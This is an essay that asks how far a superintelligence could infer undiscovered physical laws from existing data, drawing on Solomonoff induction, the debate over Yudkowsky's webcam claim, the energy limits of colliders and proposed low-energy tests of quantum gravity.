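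The agreement between the 1981 and 2021 estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because Harwit drew up both lists. The 1981 list counts "stars", "infrared stars" and "X-ray stars" separately, and merging or splitting such entries changes the estimate. Wilkinson, Kellermann and colleagues repeat his figure of 30 to 40 per cent in *The Exploration of the Unknown*, but acknowledge that its accuracy can be doubted. The 2003 figure also left out gravitational waves. Physicists detected them in 2015 and found pairs of merging black holes that no telescope had shown.

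A bigger difficulty in estimating how many laws are missing is that Harwit counted phenomena rather than laws. Astronomers explain pulsars, quasars and ring systems with laws that physicists already had or found in other ways. Forty undiscovered phenomena could involve several new laws or none. The formula is also hard to apply to the laws themselves. Physicists have found neutrino mass separately with neutrinos from the Sun, the atmosphere, reactors and accelerators, so it counts as a law recaptured several times. All the evidence for dark matter comes from gravity, so it counts as one kind of capture, however many telescopes contribute.

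The estimate could instead use independent discoveries by different people. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure how often researchers hit on the same idea separately, and in one dataset the rate is only about 2 to 3 per cent. So few duplicates would imply a huge stock of unfound ideas if finding an idea once didn't change its chance of being found again, as the formula assumes. But researchers read each other's papers and drop projects that someone else has finished, which makes duplicates rarer however many ideas remain.

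### Instruments and theoretical tools

Harwit's histories are more useful on how discoveries happen. Most of the phenomena that astronomers discovered between 1954 and 1979 were found within five years of the technique that made them possible, and none were found with an instrument more than 25 years old. Wilkinson and colleagues list 17 key discoveries in radio astronomy, 11 of which did not result directly from theory. In two cases, including the background radiation, theorists had made a correct prediction that the discoverers did not use. *Discovering the Unexpected in Astronomical Survey Data* (2016) reviews the Hubble Space Telescope's ten greatest discoveries, as ranked by National Geographic. Five were unplanned, and only one had been a key project in the proposal for the telescope.

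Human theorists predicted few of these things, but they may still have been predictable. Pulsars follow from known physics, and theorists had proposed neutron stars more than thirty years before anyone detected a pulsar. A mind better at calculation might have worked out that a spinning neutron star would sweep radio beams across the sky.

Harwit also thinks theoretical tools, as distinct from ideas, matter as much as instruments. In the 1930s physicists had too many ideas about why the Sun shines. Robert Atkinson and Fritz Houtermans had suggested in 1929 that nuclei fuse by quantum tunnelling, but they had little evidence and most people ignored them. Hans Bethe settled the question in 1939 by calculating the energy output from laboratory data on nuclei and showing that it matches the Sun's. A stronger intelligence would be well suited to calculations like Bethe's, provided the necessary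 measurements had already been made.

### Whether discoveries are becoming rarer

Several studies suggest that research is yielding less and less, as one might expect if few laws were left to find, though none of them measures the discovery of laws directly.

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists defined research productivity in 2020 as the growth rate of an output divided by the number of researchers working on it. They found that keeping chip density doubling at its usual rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity had halved about every 13 years. But this measure is based on the assumption that constant research effort should produce constant percentage growth. Thomas Philippon has argued that productivity grows by roughly constant amounts. If he is right, percentage growth falls even when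 each researcher adds as much as before.

In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk used citations to measure how disruptive 45 million scientific papers were. Their index is +1 if later papers cite a work without citing what it built on, and −1 if they always cite both. The average for the physical sciences fell from 0.36 in 1945 to about zero in 2010. Vincent Holst and colleagues objected in 2024 that many old papers appear in the database with no references, which automatically gives them a score of +1. They argued that much of the decline disappears when these papers are excluded. Park's group replied that the decline remains after correcting for this. Even in the original data, the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant while the number of ordinary ones grew enormously.

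The evidence closest to fundamental physics comes from a survey that Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen published in 2018. They asked 93 physicists at leading universities to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries and say which was more important. The physicists rated work from the 1910s to the 1930s most highly. They rated later work lower, apart from a partial recovery in the 1960s due to the discovery of the cosmic microwave background and the Standard Model. Collison and Nielsen left out work from the 1990s onwards because it had won too few prizes, which they also took as a bad sign.

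Old discoveries have an advantage in such comparisons. Every physics student learns quantum mechanics, and ninety years of later work depends on it. Nobody could have foreseen that in 1935, just as nobody yet knows how much will depend on neutrino mass. The Nobel committee also often waits decades to recognize a discovery, so the shortage of prizes for recent work partly reflects that delay. Still, the survey is probably right that no decade since the 1970s has changed the known fundamental laws as much as the 1920s did.

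The decline in yield doesn't show how many laws remain to be found. Carl Anderson discovered the positron in 1932 with a cloud chamber, whereas finding the Higgs boson took several thousand physicists and a collider that cost billions of dollars. Costs would rise like this if physicists had found nearly every law, but also if hundreds remained and all of them needed more energy than present machines can supply. The falling yield shows that the next discovery will be expensive with current methods, but it doesn't rule out a cheaper method.

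The rate of discovery can also recover with little warning. When Michelson gave his speech in 1894, physicists had been using tubes that can produce X-rays for about twenty years, and a few had noticed fogged photographic plates nearby. Wilhelm Röntgen worked out the cause in 1895.

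## How much can be inferred from existing data

McKellar's 1941 temperature for interstellar gas shows that published data can contain a discovery nobody has noticed. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky went much further in *That Alien Message* (2008), claiming that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. If he is right, the data physicists already have might be enough to reveal the missing laws.

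The claim comes after a story about a civilization in which Einsteins are common. Stars start to flicker, sending the Earth one bit per second, and after about seven weeks they have sent a grid of some four million bits. After years of study, two theories remain. Either the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space, or it encodes a set of cells changing by simple rules. Ten years after the first grid, a second one begins to arrive, and its first 128 bits, about two minutes of flickering, fit only the five-dimensional theory. A few grids later, the scientists can predict what comes next almost exactly.

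Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein was far from using his evidence efficiently. But in his story, brilliant people think for years without settling which of two theories is right, until two minutes of new data settles it.

### The best possible learner

Yudkowsky measures efficiency against Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what is producing the observations and gives shorter programs more weight.

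Suppose the observations so far form a string of bits, x. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, give its probability as

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

where the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, leaving out programs with superfluous bits at the end. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. As observations arrive, the reasoner discards the programs that got them wrong. To predict the next bit, it compares the total weight of the surviving programs that continue with a 1 and of those that continue with a 0.

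If a 100-bit program and a 110-bit program both reproduce the data, the shorter one has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight. A program that lists the observations also reproduces the data, but it is so long that its weight is tiny.

According to Yudkowsky, no reasoner can expect one new bit of data to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Picking one theory out of 100 million equally likely ones therefore takes about 27 bits, since 2²⁷ is about 134 million. With only 20 bits, about a hundred candidates would remain.

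Solomonoff's reasoner does very well by this standard. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that if a program of L bits generates the observations, the reasoner makes at most about 1.4L wrong predictions, however long the observations continue. For a program of 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, that is at most about 11,000 mistakes. One uncompressed webcam frame of ordinary size contains 22 million bits, which makes the claim about the apple sound less absurd.

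However, the guarantee limits how many mistakes the reasoner makes, but not when. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that an environment can produce a long, simple sequence and then suddenly switch to a complicated one. A law that matters only at energies nobody has reached could cause a similar switch. A perfect learner might predict every measurement in today's archives and then start making mistakes when a new accelerator reaches those energies.

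### Why no real mind can be this learner

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. It requires knowing which programs reproduce the data, but some programs run forever without producing any more output, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all of them. A real machine could stop searching after a fixed time and use the programs it had found, but it would be a weaker learner.

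*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) explains one drawback of this, using an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by checking which bit the predictor rates as more likely to come next and writing down the other one. A computer can generate this sequence, so it follows a definite rule, yet the predictor never does better on it than random guessing. Every mind that works by computation therefore has some pattern it cannot learn. This means that no real mind has the ideal predictor's guarantee, though it gives no reason to think the laws of physics are such a pattern.

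The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Neth illustrates this with Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald seen so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". People find the first simpler, but in a language with "grue" as a basic word, the second would be as short. Ideal reasoners that use different languages almost certainly come to agree as data accumulate, but Neth shows that the approximations a computer can run may not. Even for ideal reasoners, agreement in the long run gives little guidance on what to believe after three frames.

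### What a webcam leaves open

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied to Yudkowsky in 2023, accepting that the first few images contain a lot of information. A superintelligence might work out from them that the apple is a solid object in three-dimensional space and that it is speeding up. But many different laws would produce that acceleration. The ground might exert the same force on everything, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation looks extravagant by comparison, because it needs an unseen body about 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in the picture.

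An apple dropped at the first frame of a 30-frame-per-second webcam video would fall about 5 millimetres by the second frame and 22 millimetres by the third. Three positions are just enough to calculate an acceleration, but not to check whether it is constant.

More frames would allow that check, but they would not let the reasoner infer Newton's law. Under Newton's law, gravity grows slightly stronger as the apple approaches the Earth's centre. Over a one-metre fall, this moves the apple about 50 nanometres farther than a constant force would, or roughly a ten-thousandth of a pixel. Air resistance shortens the same fall by 3 or 4 millimetres. The two effects also build up in nearly the same way during the fall, so a constant force with air resistance 14 parts per million weaker would fit the video as well as Newton's law does. The reasoner could separate the two effects by dropping objects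 of different densities in a vacuum, but that would be a new experiment.

The attraction between two apples is no easier to see. By Newton's law, two apples of 0.1 kilograms each, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. Each would accelerate at about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. This is more than ten times the acceleration in titotal's post, which uses the same number for the force and the acceleration without dividing by the mass. In ten seconds, each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres. Alone in empty space, they would meet in about 30 hours, not the five days given in the post. The corrected motion is still far too small for a webcam to detect. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with 0.02 newtons, over seven billion times the force of attraction between the apples.

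titotal adds that two apples falling side by side without approaching each other seem to count against Newton, if the viewer knows nothing of the Earth's mass. That is fair. But the fact that different masses fall at the same rate was also Einstein's main clue to general relativity. So a video with no measurable trace of relativity could still suggest the theory to a mind that was good enough at geometry.

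The two pictures in titotal's post, of an apple and some grass, are computer graphics made with software that contains neither Newton's law nor Einstein's. Some readers objected that a real photograph would hold more clues, especially in the light. One proposed that a superintelligence could derive Maxwell's equations from reflections on the apple, and then derive relativity from those equations. But an ordinary webcam records only three numbers for each pixel, for broad bands of red, green and blue, so it blurs away the narrow spectral lines that helped physicists discover quantum mechanics.

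### Whether relativity could be the simpler guess

When two theories fit the frames equally well, the choice between them depends on which was more plausible beforehand. titotal assumes that was Newton's. A commenter disagreed, arguing that Newton's law seems simpler mainly because people learn it first. A mind that already had quantum field theory might find general relativity more natural, because the theory of a massless spin-2 particle reduces to it at low energies.

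titotal answered that Newton's law takes fewer symbols to write, and that a programmer simulating an apple would use an even simpler rule, a constant downward acceleration. The commenter replied that this confuses a simple law with a law that is easy to compute. The equations of the strong force are short and elegant, but solving them takes supercomputers. titotal then accepted that relativity could be the simpler theory for someone who knew everything Einstein knew. But three frames of an apple would not supply Maxwell's equations or the evidence that light always travels at the same speed.

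Small differences in program length greatly change the probabilities in Solomonoff's scheme. Suppose a program with a constant downward acceleration is 500 bits shorter than one with general relativity, and both reproduce the frames. The reasoner would then favour constant acceleration by 2⁵⁰⁰ to 1, or about 10¹⁵⁰ to 1. General relativity would have a nonzero but negligible probability.

The comparison could come out differently if the program has to account for the apple itself as well as its fall. Newtonian mechanics does not explain why atoms are stable, so a Newtonian program would need separate rules for the apple's firmness and colour. Quantum theory might replace those rules. But a program that starts from fundamental laws describes a whole universe, and it must also specify which part the camera shows. *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009) argues that a theory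 of everything is useful only if it includes this information about the observer.

About 360 bits are enough to pick out any cubic millimetre of the observable universe and any thirtieth of a second in its history. The random quantum events that led to this particular apple may take many more bits to specify, because the laws do not fix their outcomes. Nobody in the exchange worked out the total, so it remains unclear which program is shorter. The commenter who argued that relativity might be simpler did not defend the claim about three frames.

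### Considering a theory and having reason to believe it

Part of the dispute is about what Yudkowsky meant. titotal took him to mean that a superintelligence would give Newtonian gravity a high probability after three frames, and general relativity a fairly high one after a frame of the apple and a frame of grass. Yudkowsky made the weaker claim that relativity would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", perhaps a less likely one than Newton's theory.

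The weaker claim is trivially true for Solomonoff's reasoner. Before the first frame arrives, its list already contains every theory that a computer can simulate, so relativity is there before the reasoner sees the apple.

Yudkowsky argues in *Einstein's Arrogance* that a mind with limited time needs evidence to decide which theories deserve attention, as well as to test them. Even a hunch cannot reliably pick out the right theory without enough evidence. Someone who has reached the right theory therefore probably already has good grounds for believing it. On this view, Einstein was entitled to be confident in general relativity before the 1919 eclipse observations tested it.

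Commenters replied that Einstein might have been lucky. Many theorists have been just as sure of elegant theories that turned out to be wrong, and their confidence is forgotten. This is a reasonable objection to drawing broad conclusions from one success. But Einstein had few theories to choose from, because his had to agree with Newton's for weak gravity, be consistent with special relativity and predict that all bodies fall alike.

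In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky says that Einstein had almost no experimental data when he invented general relativity. This is true of data that contradicted Newton, but Einstein also had Newton's and Maxwell's laws, which summarize an enormous number of measurements. His success shows how much a great thinker can do with well-tested laws that don't quite fit together. An intelligence with only a webcam would not start with such laws.

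Physicists today are closer to Einstein's situation than to the one in the webcam example. They have two excellent theories that conflict, and they have thought of many candidates for dark matter and many explanations for neutrino masses. They mainly lack a reason to believe one over the others.

### Data that two theories predict equally

Bayes' rule shows why more thought about the same data may not supply that reason. For two theories A and B, it says

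odds of A against B after the data = odds before × (probability of the data if A is true ÷ probability of the data if B is true).

Suppose the odds start at 100 to 1 in favour of A. If the probability of every possible result is the same under both theories, the fraction is exactly 1. Each measurement then multiplies the odds by 1, so after a million measurements they are still 100 to 1.

Now suppose that A's and B's predictions for a new measurement differ by five standard errors, and the result matches B's exactly. If the errors are normally distributed, that result is e^12.5, or about 270,000, times as probable under B as under A. The odds are now about 2,700 to 1 in favour of B.

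Repeating a measurement can distinguish between theories that predict slightly different results, but not between theories that predict the same result. If the predictions differ by a thousandth of a standard error, about 25 million independent measurements give evidence as strong as a single measurement for which the predictions differ by five standard errors.

A stronger intelligence could still change the odds by finding a mistake in how they were calculated. Using Bayes' rule requires knowing what each theory predicts, and physicists often get this wrong or cannot work it out. For example, the muon's magnetism seemed to be evidence for new particles until theorists improved their calculation of what existing theory predicts. A stronger intelligence might also discover that two theories thought to agree differ on a measurement that has already been made, or that one of them contradicts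 itself. But if two consistent theories predict the same data, the choice between them depends on their starting odds.

### How high energies hide

The Standard Model and a fuller theory can make almost the same predictions for every experiment within reach. The effects of new physics above a cutoff Λ shrink by about (E/Λ)² in colliders, just as they do in chemistry. For collisions at 10³ GeV and a cutoff at the Planck scale, 10¹⁹ GeV, this gives

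(10³/10¹⁹)² = 10⁻³².

Quantum processes are random, so counts of events fluctuate. Physicists need at least about 1/f² events to distinguish a fractional change f from these fluctuations, even with a perfect detector.

| Cutoff energy | Typical effect at 10³ GeV | Events needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ GeV | 10⁻² | 10⁴ |
| 10⁶ GeV | 10⁻⁶ | 10¹² |
| 10¹⁰ GeV | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10²⁸ |
| 10¹⁵ GeV | 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁴⁸ |
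| 10¹⁹ GeV | 10⁻³² | 10⁶⁴ |

The LHC's two largest experiments have each seen on the order of 10¹⁶ proton collisions, and in most of them the colliding quarks and gluons had far less than 10³ GeV. Even if every collision could be used, random fluctuations would hide any change smaller than about one part in 10⁸. A Planck-scale effect of this kind is 10²⁴ times smaller than that. Cleverer analysis can remove errors in the detector and in the theory, but if quantum mechanics is right, it cannot predict the random outcomes that hide the effect.

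### How high energies can show

Some effects of high-energy physics are much easier to see, because the known laws predict nothing in their place or because they build up over a long distance. Neutrino mass has both advantages. The original Standard Model gives neutrinos no mass at all, so any mass stands out. In the simplest account, which is the seesaw formula with a coupling of 1, the mass shrinks with only one power of the cutoff:

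m ≈ v²/Λ.

With v = 174 GeV, a neutrino mass of 0.05 eV, or 5 × 10⁻¹¹ GeV, gives

Λ ≈ 174²/(5 × 10⁻¹¹) ≈ 6 × 10¹⁴ GeV,

which is roughly 10¹⁵ GeV, far above anything a collider can reach.

Physicists can detect such tiny masses because neutrinos travel a long way. Each neutrino is a combination of waves with slightly different masses. At an energy of 1 GeV, the frequencies of two of these waves differ by only about one part in 10²¹. But over 500 kilometres each wave goes through about 4 × 10²⁰ cycles, which puts the two half a cycle out of step. If the types of neutrino are strongly mixed, that is enough to change one type almost completely into others.

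The measured mass is good evidence that a law is missing, but it does little to show at what energy to look for it, because particles near 1 GeV with a much weaker coupling would produce the same mass.

Searches for rare events can be just as informative. Many theories that unite the three non-gravitational forces predict that protons very occasionally decay, which in the Standard Model essentially never happens. The Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan has monitored nearly 10³⁴ protons in a tank of water since 1996 without a convincing sign of decay. For decay into a positron and a neutral pion, its data imply an average lifetime of more than 2 × 10³⁴ years. In simple versions of these theories, this means that the particles carrying the new force must be heavier than several times 10¹⁵ GeV. Existing data have therefore ruled out some theories about physics at energies about a trillion times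 higher than those of LHC collisions.

### Unread evidence in the archives

A better understanding of old data can correct a result without a new experiment. For example, LEP's count of light neutrino types was 2.984, two standard errors below 3, which was a possible hint of new physics. In 2019, almost twenty years after LEP shut down, physicists noticed that the electric charge of each bunch of particles slightly bent the paths of electrons and positrons scattered in its collisions. Some of these missed the detectors used to count collisions, so the experiments had slightly undercounted the collisions. This correction and a better calculation of the scattering rate raised the count of neutrino types to 2.9963 ± 0.0074, which agrees well with 3.

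Reanalysis can also create an anomaly. In 2022 the CDF team at Fermilab used collisions it had recorded up to 2011 to publish a W boson mass of 80,433.5 ± 9.4 million eV, about 7σ above the Standard Model's prediction. The ATLAS team at CERN re-examined its own 2011 data and in 2024 reported 80,366.5 ± 15.9 million eV, which agrees with the prediction. That year CMS, the other large LHC experiment, also reported a value consistent with the prediction, using later data. Most likely CDF's analysis contains an error that nobody has found. A stronger intelligence with the full records might find it, and would probably trace more anomalies to such errors than it confirmed.

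Astronomers have found new phenomena in old recordings. In 2007 Duncan Lorimer and colleagues reported a radio burst lasting a few thousandths of a second, which the Parkes telescope in Australia had recorded in 2001. It was the first known fast radio burst, and astronomers have since detected thousands. Researchers outside the LIGO and Virgo teams have reported more than a dozen additional candidate black hole mergers from those teams' public gravitational-wave data. So far, none of these finds has required a new fundamental law.

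In 2019 a group of theorists tried the same approach in particle physics. They used public CMS data from 2011 to look for unknown particles that decay into two muons, in a kind of collision that earlier searches had not focused on, and found no significant signal. But one search covers only a small part of what an archive might contain, and a stronger intelligence could test far more patterns than people have time for.

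Trying more patterns also produces more false alarms. A mind that tests a billion independent patterns in data that contain nothing new should expect nearly 600 to reach 5σ by chance. It would need a higher standard of proof, or good theoretical reasons for testing some patterns before others. It could also check a pattern found in one experiment against another experiment's archive, which would rule out most chance results. Human teams do this too, but different data formats and incomplete records make it slow.

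Some of the evidence that experiments produce is never stored. Bunches of protons cross up to 40 million times a second inside each of the LHC's two largest experiments, which keep full records of only a few thousand of those crossings each second. Electronics and software choose which ones to keep within seconds, using rules that physicists wrote to select the kinds of event they thought worth studying. If none of those rules selected the traces of an unknown particle, the LHC may have produced it many times without leaving any record to reanalyse.

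## What new experiments would require

Nobody can analyse collisions that no machine has produced or no detector has recorded. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, uses particle physics as an example of a field where more intelligence might not help much. He argues that particle physicists are very ingenious and already have a wide range of theories, but that accelerators give them too little data to choose between those theories. He is not sure that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

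Critics answer that nobody knows what a far better mind could do with today's data and instruments. Some people are much better at physics than others, even though human brains are all about the same size and use about the same power, so it would be surprising if the best physicists were close to any limit. One critic adds that the known laws fit on a postcard, and that a mind with enough computing power could work out their consequences without experiments. That is a good argument about derived principles such as superconductivity, but the same critic accepts that finding the fundamental laws themselves takes experiments.

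Amodei also allows that intelligence could do more than his example suggests. He expects some limits that are strict in the short run to loosen later, as intelligence helps build new tools for collecting data. How much they can loosen depends on what tools are needed.

### A collider for the Planck scale

A magnetic field bends the path of a charged particle into a circle. The magnetic force on a particle with charge e and speed v in a field B is evB, and holding a particle of momentum p on a circle of radius r takes a force of pv/r. Setting the two equal gives p = eBr, or in the units that collider physicists use,

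momentum in GeV ≈ 0.3 × field in tesla × bending radius in metres.

Near the speed of light, a particle's momentum in these units equals its energy. The LHC's magnets reach 8.3 tesla and bend protons with a radius of 2,800 metres. The rule therefore gives 0.3 × 8.3 × 2,800, or about 7,000 GeV, which is the LHC's design energy per proton. The tunnel's average radius is larger, about 4,200 metres, because parts of the tunnel are straight.

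For the Planck energy of 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV, the same magnets would need a bending radius of

1.2 × 10¹⁹ / (0.3 × 8.3) ≈ 4.8 × 10¹⁸ metres,

or about 500 light-years. One lap would take roughly 3,200 years. Stronger magnets shrink the ring only in proportion, so to fit it inside the orbit of Neptune, engineers would need fields of about nine million tesla. The strongest steady fields that laboratories have produced are around 45 tesla.

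Physicists have outlined designs for colliders far bigger than the LHC. *The Case for Space-Based Particle Colliders* (2026) lists one with a radius of 320 kilometres, 100 metres below the surface of the Gulf of Mexico, which would collide protons at about 500,000 GeV. It also lists one around the Moon, which would reach 14 million GeV. Even the lunar collider would fall short of the Planck scale by a factor of nearly a trillion.

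The 500 light-years also leave out radiation. A charged particle gives off energy whenever its path bends, and *Is the Planck Momentum Attainable?* gives the loss per turn as

(4πα/3) × ħc × γ⁴/R,

where α is the fine-structure constant, R is the radius and γ is the particle's energy divided by the energy of its mass. A proton at the Planck energy has a γ of about 1.3 × 10¹⁹, and the fourth power makes the loss enormous. *Some Speculations on the Ultimate Planck Energy* takes a ring with a radius of 10²⁶ metres, roughly the distance light could travel in the age of the universe. Even there, the proton would lose all its energy in 10⁻¹⁴ of a turn.

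A straight accelerator avoids this loss but has to give particles all their energy in one pass. At 100 million volts per metre, about the best that conventional accelerating structures can do, it would have to be about 13,000 light-years long to reach the Planck energy. Plasma waves can accelerate particles about a thousand times more strongly, but so far only over short stages. *Ultimate Colliders* (2023) calculates that a collider of 500,000 GeV, less than a ten-trillionth of the Planck energy, would need 100,000 stages of 5 GeV each. A single beam at the Planck energy would need more than 10¹⁸ such stages.

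Some physicists are more optimistic. *Future Colliders for Particle Physics* (2018) estimates that a Planck-energy collider would measure about 10¹⁰ metres, roughly a tenth of the distance from the Earth to the Sun, if it could use the strongest electric field that empty space can sustain before it breaks down into electrons and positrons. It cites an earlier judgement that a Planck-energy collider the size of the Solar System is "not an inconceivable task for an advanced technological society". But *SETI at Planck Energy* (2015) argues that a machine made of ordinary atoms would have to be much larger, and estimates a width of several thousand times the Earth–Sun distance for magnetic fields of 100,000 tesla.

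Gravity rules out reaching the Planck energy with an electric field that fills a region as wide as it is long. A field strong enough to give a proton that energy as it crossed the region would contain so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. *Is the Planck Momentum Attainable?* concludes that no such arrangement can work. The argument doesn't apply to a long, thin accelerator, because its field fills a much smaller volume.

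Such an accelerator would still have trouble making particles collide. At the Planck energy, two particles would have to pass within about a Planck length, 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, for the quantum effects of gravity to be strong. Each particle is therefore a target of roughly 3 × 10⁻⁶⁶ square centimetres. With beams as dense as those the LHC's designers planned, physicists would wait about 10²⁴ years for one such collision. A stronger intelligence might find a way to squeeze the beams more tightly, but it would have to improve on the LHC by a factor of more than 10²⁰.

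### The colliders physicists plan to build

The LHC is expected to run until the end of 2041, with more intense beams in its last decade. In May 2026, CERN (2026) announced that its Council prefers an electron-positron collider, the FCC-ee, as the next flagship and aims to decide on it by 2028. CERN Courier's *CERN Council updates the European Strategy* (2026) describes a ring 90.7 kilometres around, more than three times as long as the LHC. Its collisions would reach at most 365 GeV, according to Superinteressante's *Comitê oficializa planos de construir o maior acelerador de partículas do mundo* (2026). That is far less than the LHC's 13,600 GeV, but electrons have no known parts to share the energy, so their collisions are much easier to interpret.

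The FCC-ee's tunnel could later house a proton collider, the FCC-hh. In 2019 its designers were aiming for 100,000 GeV with 16-tesla magnets. The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) lowers this to 84,600 GeV with 14-tesla magnets, which are closer to what manufacturers can make. The collider rule gives a bending radius of about 10 kilometres for 42,300 GeV per proton at 14 tesla, which is less than the tunnel's average radius of 14.4 kilometres.

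| Collider | Collision energy | Estimated cost | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LHC | 13,600 GeV | already built | runs until 2041 |
| FCC-ee | 90 to 365 GeV | about 15 billion Swiss francs | decision by 2028, start in the late 2040s |
| FCC-hh, in the same tunnel | about 85,000 GeV | a further 18.9 billion francs | mid-2070s |
| Muon collider at CERN | up to 7,600 GeV | only indicative | no firm date |

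The FCC-ee has not yet secured its funding. Swissinfo's *Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* reports that CERN expects half the money from member states and that private donors have promised 860 million euros. Even if the European Union contributes as hoped, about 4 billion francs are still missing. Germany, the largest contributor, objects to using the Union's long-term budget. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *CERN* (2026), a Greek report of an interview with CERN's head, describes him as still touring European capitals for support in October. China has put off a decision on its own large collider until 2030, and Japan has made little progress towards the linear collider it has been discussing for years.

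The US Congress cancelled an 83-kilometre collider in Texas in 1993, after construction had begun (Canelli 2026, *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*). It would have collided protons at about three times the LHC's energy.

Arduini, Benedikt and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative evaluation of future collider options*, estimate that the FCC-hh could start in the mid-2050s if CERN built it directly and only technical work limited the pace. The planned start is about twenty years later, mostly because the FCC-ee would run first and money is short. An intelligence that could design cheaper magnets would help a good deal, because the *Physics Briefing Book* (2025) attributes about 10 billion of the FCC-hh's 18.9 billion francs to them. Another possibility is to collide muons, which are 207 times as heavy as electrons and so radiate about two billion times less in a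 ring at the same energy. But muons decay within microseconds, and Arduini and colleagues say that nobody has yet shown that a muon beam can be compressed well enough in that time.

Even the proposed FCC-hh collider would reach only about six times the LHC's energy. That increase is less than one of the fifteen powers of ten between the LHC's energy and the Planck energy.

### Experiments that need less energy

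Physicists can detect some heavy particles without producing them, by measuring ordinary particles precisely enough. The FCC-ee should produce about 6 × 10¹² Z bosons, whereas LEP's experiments recorded about 17 million. If measurement errors came only from chance, they would shrink by a factor of about 600. Since the effects of heavy particles fall with the square of their mass, physicists could then detect particles up to about 24 times heavier. In practice, imperfect detectors and calculations will reduce this gain.

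Some measurements of this kind need only a laboratory room. If the electron's charge were slightly off-centre along its spin axis, its energy in an electric field would depend on which way the spin pointed. A group in Boulder, Colorado, looked for this effect in electrically charged molecules of hafnium fluoride, where the electric field acting on the electron is far stronger than any that engineers can make. In 2023 the group reported that any offset is smaller than 4.1 × 10⁻³⁰ centimetres. This result excludes many theories with new particles above 10¹³ eV, about a hundred times the energy that Carroll takes collisions to have explored. If the group one day finds an effect, it will be evidence of a new difference between matter and antimatter, but many theories could match that single number.

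Nature also accelerates particles for nothing. The most energetic cosmic rays have more than 10²⁰ eV, or 10¹¹ GeV. When such a proton hits another at rest in the atmosphere, the energy available to the collision is

√(2 × 10¹¹ × 0.94) ≈ 430,000 GeV,

about 30 times the LHC's. Physicists discovered the positron and the muon in cosmic rays, but the most energetic ones are extremely rare. The Pierre Auger Observatory in Argentina covers 3,000 square kilometres and records only a few of them a year. Its detectors see the shower of particles that reaches the ground, from which it is hard to work out what happened in the original collision.

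Distance can make tiny effects measurable, as it does with neutrino masses. In some speculative theories of quantum gravity, light travels slower or faster by a fraction equal to its energy divided by the Planck energy. For a photon of 31 GeV the fraction is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, but over seven billion years of travel it would add up to at least half a second. In 2009 physicists using the Fermi space telescope reported a photon of this energy from a distant explosion that had arrived less than a second after the explosion's first light. In 2024 physicists at a Chinese observatory ruled out the effect even if it were ten times weaker. These observations test physics at the Planck scale, but if the effect depended on the square of the energy ratio, the 31 GeV photon's delay would be about 10⁻¹⁸ seconds, which is too short to measure.

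The early universe is the closest thing physicists have to a high-energy laboratory. If inflation happened, it may have taken place at energies up to about 10²⁵ eV, and it would have produced gravitational waves that left a swirling pattern in the polarization of the cosmic microwave background. A team at the South Pole reported detecting this pattern in 2014, but dust in our galaxy had produced most or all of the signal. By 2021 the team had still not found the pattern from gravitational waves, which implied that any inflation took place below about 1.5 × 10²⁵ eV. The strength of the waves varies as the fourth power of the energy, so if inflation took place at a tenth of that energy, the signal would be ten thousand times weaker.

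Astronomers also have only one universe to observe, while quantum theory predicts the average strength of the ripples over many. For the broadest pattern they use, the sky provides only five independent numbers, so any estimate of the average has an uncertainty of √(2/5), or 63 per cent. Better telescopes and cleverer analysis cannot reduce this uncertainty.

### Whether gravity can entangle two masses

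Physicists may be able to test whether gravity obeys quantum rules without approaching the Planck energy. In 2017 Sougato Bose and colleagues, and separately Chiara Marletto and Vlatko Vedral, proposed testing whether two small objects can become entangled through gravity alone.

In Bose's version, the objects are diamonds of about 10⁻¹⁴ kilograms each, a few thousandths of a millimetre across. The experimenter puts each diamond into a quantum combination of two positions, left and right, about a quarter of a millimetre apart. The pair then has four possible arrangements, with different distances between the diamonds and so different gravitational energies. In quantum theory, an energy difference makes the parts of a combination drift out of step. After a time t, gravity shifts an arrangement with separation d by an angle of

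Gm²t/(ħd).

Over 2.5 seconds, with a closest separation of 0.2 millimetres, the phase shifts by about 0.8 radians, which is large for a quantum experiment. It shifts less in the other arrangements, so if gravity follows quantum rules, the diamonds end up entangled. The experimenters would check for entanglement by measuring a spin attached to each diamond.

The usual argument is that two separate objects can't become entangled by exchanging only classical signals, so if gravity entangled the diamonds, it couldn't be a purely classical field. In October 2025, Joseph Aziz and Richard Howl disputed this in Nature. They described matter with quantum field theory and calculated that a classical gravitational field could also produce some entanglement, with the help of short-lived matter particles passing between the objects. Marletto, Vedral and others soon replied that the quantum matter, not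 the classical field, would then be responsible for the entanglement. Aziz and Howl also found that their effect depends on the masses and distances differently than entanglement from quantum gravity would, so experimenters could avoid an ambiguous result by choosing conditions in which the effect would be negligible.

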